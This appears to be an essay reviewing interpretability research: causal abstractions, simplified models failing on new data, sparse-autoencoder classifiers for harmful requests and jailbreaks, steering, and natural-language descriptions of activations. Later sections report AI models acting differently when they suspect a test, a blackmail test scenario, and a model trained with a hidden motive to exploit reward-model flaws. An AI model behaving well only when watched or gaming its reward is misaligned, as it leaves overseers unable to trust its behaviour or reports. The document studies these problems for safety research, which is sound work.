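| Multiple choice: distracting text | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Instruction: reworded prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

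Simulation did best on eight of the ten changes tested, but it often had no advantage on ordinary prompts. For prices in dollars, the probe scored 0.955 and simulation 0.907. With the lira sign, the probe fell to 0.627 and simulation only to 0.856. The probe had apparently learned something that correlated with right answers in dollars but didn't cause them.

The score for prices also depends on how the researchers read the model's reply. It was 0.856 when they extracted the answer from the text, but 0.624 when they used only the first few words or word fragments, which is no better than the simpler methods.

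Huang and colleagues also trained the same kind of probe on the activations where the model stores the algorithm's variables. This raised its score from 0.607 to 0.806 for names from another language, and from 0.627 to 0.693 for the lira sign. But on reworded sentences in the two-name task, this probe scored 0.665, lower than the 0.749 of a probe trained on activations outside those variables. Choosing variables for their causal role usually, but not always, improved prediction.

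A high interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) didn't guarantee good predictions either. On ordinary prompts, variables with a higher IIA generally gave better predictions, but the relation disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some states in the early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted mistakes poorly. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these states easily whether or not it then answers correctly. They propose using prediction to choose between two accounts with similar IIAs, since the usual search doesn't already optimise for it.

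### Simplified models that fail on new data

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, got a less encouraging result with small transformers that learned to close brackets. There were 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep in the training data. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. The first layer seemed to compute each position's nesting depth, and the second seemed to use this depth to find that opening bracket.

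Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer in three ways. The first kept only the few directions in which the layer's activations varied most. The second sorted the activations into clusters and replaced each one with the centre of its cluster. The third left the activations unchanged but made the layer attend only to the position with the highest score. Researchers often use such simplifications to work out what a network is doing. Friedman and colleagues ran each simplified model on new sentences and compared its answers with the original model's.

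With only four directions, the simplified model almost always gave the same answer as the original on patterns of brackets seen in training. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect. Another simplification, which attended to a single position, matched the original except on brackets nested more deeply than in training. It was slightly more accurate there, so relying on it would have led people to overestimate the original rather than underestimate it.

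The researchers found a similar gap in larger models they had trained to complete Java code. The simplified models matched the originals better on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was largest for closing brackets and for names that appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one attention head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75 per cent in Java and as little as 61 per cent in the other languages. They found no clear gap for more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because the surrounding code contains other clues about which bracket comes next.

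The bracket models show how a simplification can lose something important without any visible error on familiar data. The directions that vary most record coarse facts, such as whether the depth is odd or even, which is enough to tell depth 3 from depth 4 but not from depth 5. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports the same problem in a network that computes one easy feature and one hard one. The two strongest directions preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the simplified network had at least four directions.

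### Why both results can be true

Friedman and colleagues replaced part of the network with a simplified model and tested whether it behaved the same way. Huang and colleagues instead ran the whole network on every new prompt and used the algorithm only to check whether the usual mechanism was still working.

The algorithm for the task with two names would, on its own, have predicted the model's behaviour on reworded sentences poorly, because the algorithm is always right and the model was right only 71 per cent of the time. The study therefore shows that a causal account can help researchers detect when it no longer applies. This is useful, but less so than predicting what the network will do instead.

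The studies also chose what to keep in different ways. Two of Friedman and colleagues' simplifications depend on how much activations vary in the training data, while distributed alignment search looks for directions that change the answer. The second approach should lose fewer of the small features that matter. It could still miss a variable that the network needs only on unfamiliar inputs, because swapping activations between familiar inputs would not reveal it. Repeating the bracket experiment with directions chosen by intervention would show how much of the gap comes from choosing them by variance. Until someone does this, I would trust an account on new inputs only after testing it on some of them.

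### Sparse autoencoders and harmful requests

It is harder to test whether useful tools require faithful accounts, because a tool can work for reasons its designers didn't intend. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They reasoned that if an SAE's dictionary entries were close to the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few of them should keep working when the data change, while a probe that uses all the activations would have more opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

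The task was to detect whether a user wanted help with something harmful. The researchers trained the classifiers on activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. The 4,046 training examples included jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and requests that only look harmful, such as asking how many words a dangerous text contains. The final test had 3,850 examples, with prompts from other sources and jailbreaks the classifiers had not seen.

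The baseline, an ordinary linear probe, had an AUC of 0.999 on the new prompts. A classifier that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training data. One with about 20 entries was nearly perfect on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had expected. Further training of the SAEs on conversations closed only about half the gap.

Another comparison shows that the SAEs had lost relevant information. Smith and colleagues trained one linear probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstruction of them. The second probe's AUC was only 0.0018 lower than the first's on familiar test prompts but 0.048 lower on new ones so, as with the brackets, the simplification was noticeably worse on unfamiliar data.

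The probe only needed a direction that separates the two kinds of request, so it could succeed without a faithful account of how the model recognises harmful intent. The researchers say this direction may mix a great many concepts. The SAEs may not have been faithful either, so their failure doesn't show that a faithful account would have been useless. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of them. Smith and colleagues also came to doubt that even a perfect SAE would beat a probe on this task, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

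The SAEs did help reveal accidental differences between the harmful and harmless prompts. One of the best entries for separating the two responded to question marks, because only the harmless prompts contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before training the probes, so the SAEs probably contributed to the success of the method that beat them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simpler methods could reveal such differences about as well. They write in a post about the study, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, that SAEs repeatedly seemed to help until they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

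### Steering compared with asking

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of making a model bring a chosen concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers. It uses 500 concepts, taken from the labels of SAE entries, for each of four layers in two versions of Gemma 2. The SAE method steers the model by strengthening the entry with the right label. The other methods include asking the model to mention the concept, fine-tuning (further training of the model's weights), and several kinds of steering that learn a direction from 144 labelled examples.

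Another language model marked each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read as fluent text. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three marks. Marks of 2, 2 and 1 give

3 ÷ (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5,

and a single 0 makes the whole score 0. A method therefore gains nothing by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" if the answer no longer makes sense.

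Prompting the model, which requires no account of its internals, worked best, and fine-tuning came second. Of the other steering methods, only one that Wu and colleagues developed themselves was competitive with these two. It learns to detect a concept and to add it at the same time. The SAEs did worse than a direction calculated by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

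This ranking may partly reflect bad labels. If an entry responds to bridges in general but is labelled "Golden Gate Bridge", strengthening it will produce the wrong bridge even if the entry is a real variable of the network. When Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled examples to help select and label the entries, SAEs did nearly as well as LoRA, an efficient form of fine-tuning. They also report that with only the interpretability-based parts of their procedure, entries had surprisingly strong effects that matched their labels. These results suggest that a more faithful label makes a better tool. The near match with LoRA is weaker evidence for this, because a procedure with access to examples may pick whichever entry works, whether or not anyone has understood it.

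### Steering a model that suspects a test

In these tasks, anyone can tell from the output whether a tool has worked. It is harder to tell from the output whether a model behaves well only because it is being tested. Anthropic had this problem in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often said during safety tests that it seemed to be in a test. Its good behaviour in these tests was therefore weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere.

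Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the model's activations that represent being tested, and steered the model away from them during the tests. In some tests, the steered model behaved badly more often than the same model without steering, which suggests that these representations had been responsible for some of the good behaviour.

The method didn't require a full account of how Sonnet 4.5 recognises a test. But the conclusion does assume that steering changed the model's behaviour by reducing its suspicion that it was being tested. If the same steering direction also weakened the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, bad behaviour would increase for that reason, and researchers would wrongly attribute the increase to reduced suspicion. Steering with unrelated directions at the same strength can rule out general disruption as the cause, but not a second effect of the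 chosen direction.

I think this is the best argument that an abstraction must be faithful to be useful. A false account is good enough for making a model mention a bridge, as long as it works. But someone who wants to know why a model behaves well would be misled by a false account, and might not be able to tell from the model's output.

### Turning activations into text

A newer tool could make such investigations easier by describing activations in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One receives an activation pattern and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other receives only the text and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, measured by

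1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the activations),

which is 0 if the second copy always gives the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. The pairs reached 0.6 to 0.8 on three Claude models. Nothing in this objective requires the text to be true, or even readable. The researchers therefore start by training the writer on summaries of ordinary text, and penalise it for drifting too far from readable language.

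The descriptions have led to some correct predictions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and in one case before the prompt mentioned vodka, the only obvious clue to Russian in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples. The hypothesis was useful because they could check it without relying on the descriptions.

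They also test more directly whether the two copies invented a code that hides the real information in the text's wording or order. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French each reduced the quality of the reconstruction only slightly, whereas these changes should ruin it if the copies relied on such a code.

Editing the text description of a model's activations can test whether its content affects the model's output. When Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the description to be about a mouse. They converted the original and edited versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. This worked about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. In another test, the prompt asked for an odd number but said even numbers would earn a reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in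 the description made the model give odd numbers more often. This is better evidence than the rhyme, because the edit didn't contain the answer it produced.

The most serious criticism is that the writer's descriptions can contain made-up claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared claims in the descriptions with the text the model had been reading and found that a substantial share were false. Further training didn't reduce this share. Claims about the general subject were more reliable than claims about details. For example, a description of a text on Korean history gave the correct subject but named a source that the text never mentions. Claims that recurred at several nearby positions were more often true, and deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones. Both signs are too unreliable to show whether any single claim is true.

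These checks cover only claims about what the model has read. The interesting claims are about what it represents but doesn't say, such as a suspicion that it is being tested, and nobody can check these against the text. The researchers instead changed the situation in ways that should strengthen or weaken that suspicion. They took 50 positions from each of Opus 4.6's responses and counted the responses in which at least one of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test.

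- They compared tests with real use. The descriptions mentioned a test in 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions. The rate exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never said anything about a test.
- They rewrote prompts from 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. The rate fell or stayed the same on all of them, though several differences were small enough to be noise.
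- They steered the model towards or away from a direction for being tested, which they found by contrasting a prompt that announced a test with one that didn't. The rate rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried.

The steering result supports both methods a little, because it would be surprising for a false description and a false direction to agree so consistently. The result doesn't show how often the model suspects a test. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions mentioned a test less often than the model did in its own writing. They didn't mention one even at positions next to a written remark about being tested.

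### A tool that might already know the answer

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared the tool with others on a practical task. An AI agent had to investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden motive. The model had read invented documents about the flaws of reward models, which score answers during training, and had learned to exploit those flaws. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because the documents claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting these flaws.

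Agents with the text descriptions could do this without seeing any of the training data, whereas SAEs didn't reliably help. But when agents could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, they usually found them almost at once, and the descriptions made no difference.

It's unclear whether the descriptions helped because they were faithful. The researchers made the writer from a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained information about the invented documents. It could have drawn on that information to mention reward models, whatever the activations contained. Some evidence counts against this. The mentions were most common at the marker that opens the model's reply, where earlier research had found related features, and a writer trained on a later layer didn't produce them. But that writer was trained separately, so the comparison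 isn't conclusive. The clue was correct, so its source made no difference to the agent's task, but the source would matter to someone who wanted to know what the model was representing when it added the chocolate.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

To test whether an account is useful because it is faithful, researchers could give people the same account of two networks when it is true of only one. For example, they could train one language model to judge whether a price is within a range by checking it against each limit, and another to do so by measuring the price's distance from the midpoint. They would adjust the models until both gave the same answers on every test prompt, and use interventions to confirm that each followed the algorithm it was trained to use. They would then write an equally long and clear account of each algorithm.

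They then damage one intermediate result in each model. Damaging the first model's check on the upper limit should cause mistakes about prices that are too high but not about prices that are too low. Damaging the second model's midpoint could cause mistakes about both kinds of price. Teams who don't know which model they have must predict the mistakes and repair the model without harming its other abilities. Some teams get the account that matches their model, some get the other one, and some get none.

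Each account is true for half the teams that receive it, so differences in how well the accounts are written cancel out. If teams with the matching account do better than the rest, the account was useful because it was faithful. If matching and mismatched accounts help equally compared with having none, they were useful for some other reason, perhaps because any definite hypothesis makes people search more carefully.

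The same design would work for text descriptions. Some agents would receive descriptions of the activations they ask about, and others would receive descriptions the same writer produced from the model's activations on unrelated prompts. If the second group found the hidden motive just as often, the writer's own knowledge would be enough to explain its success.
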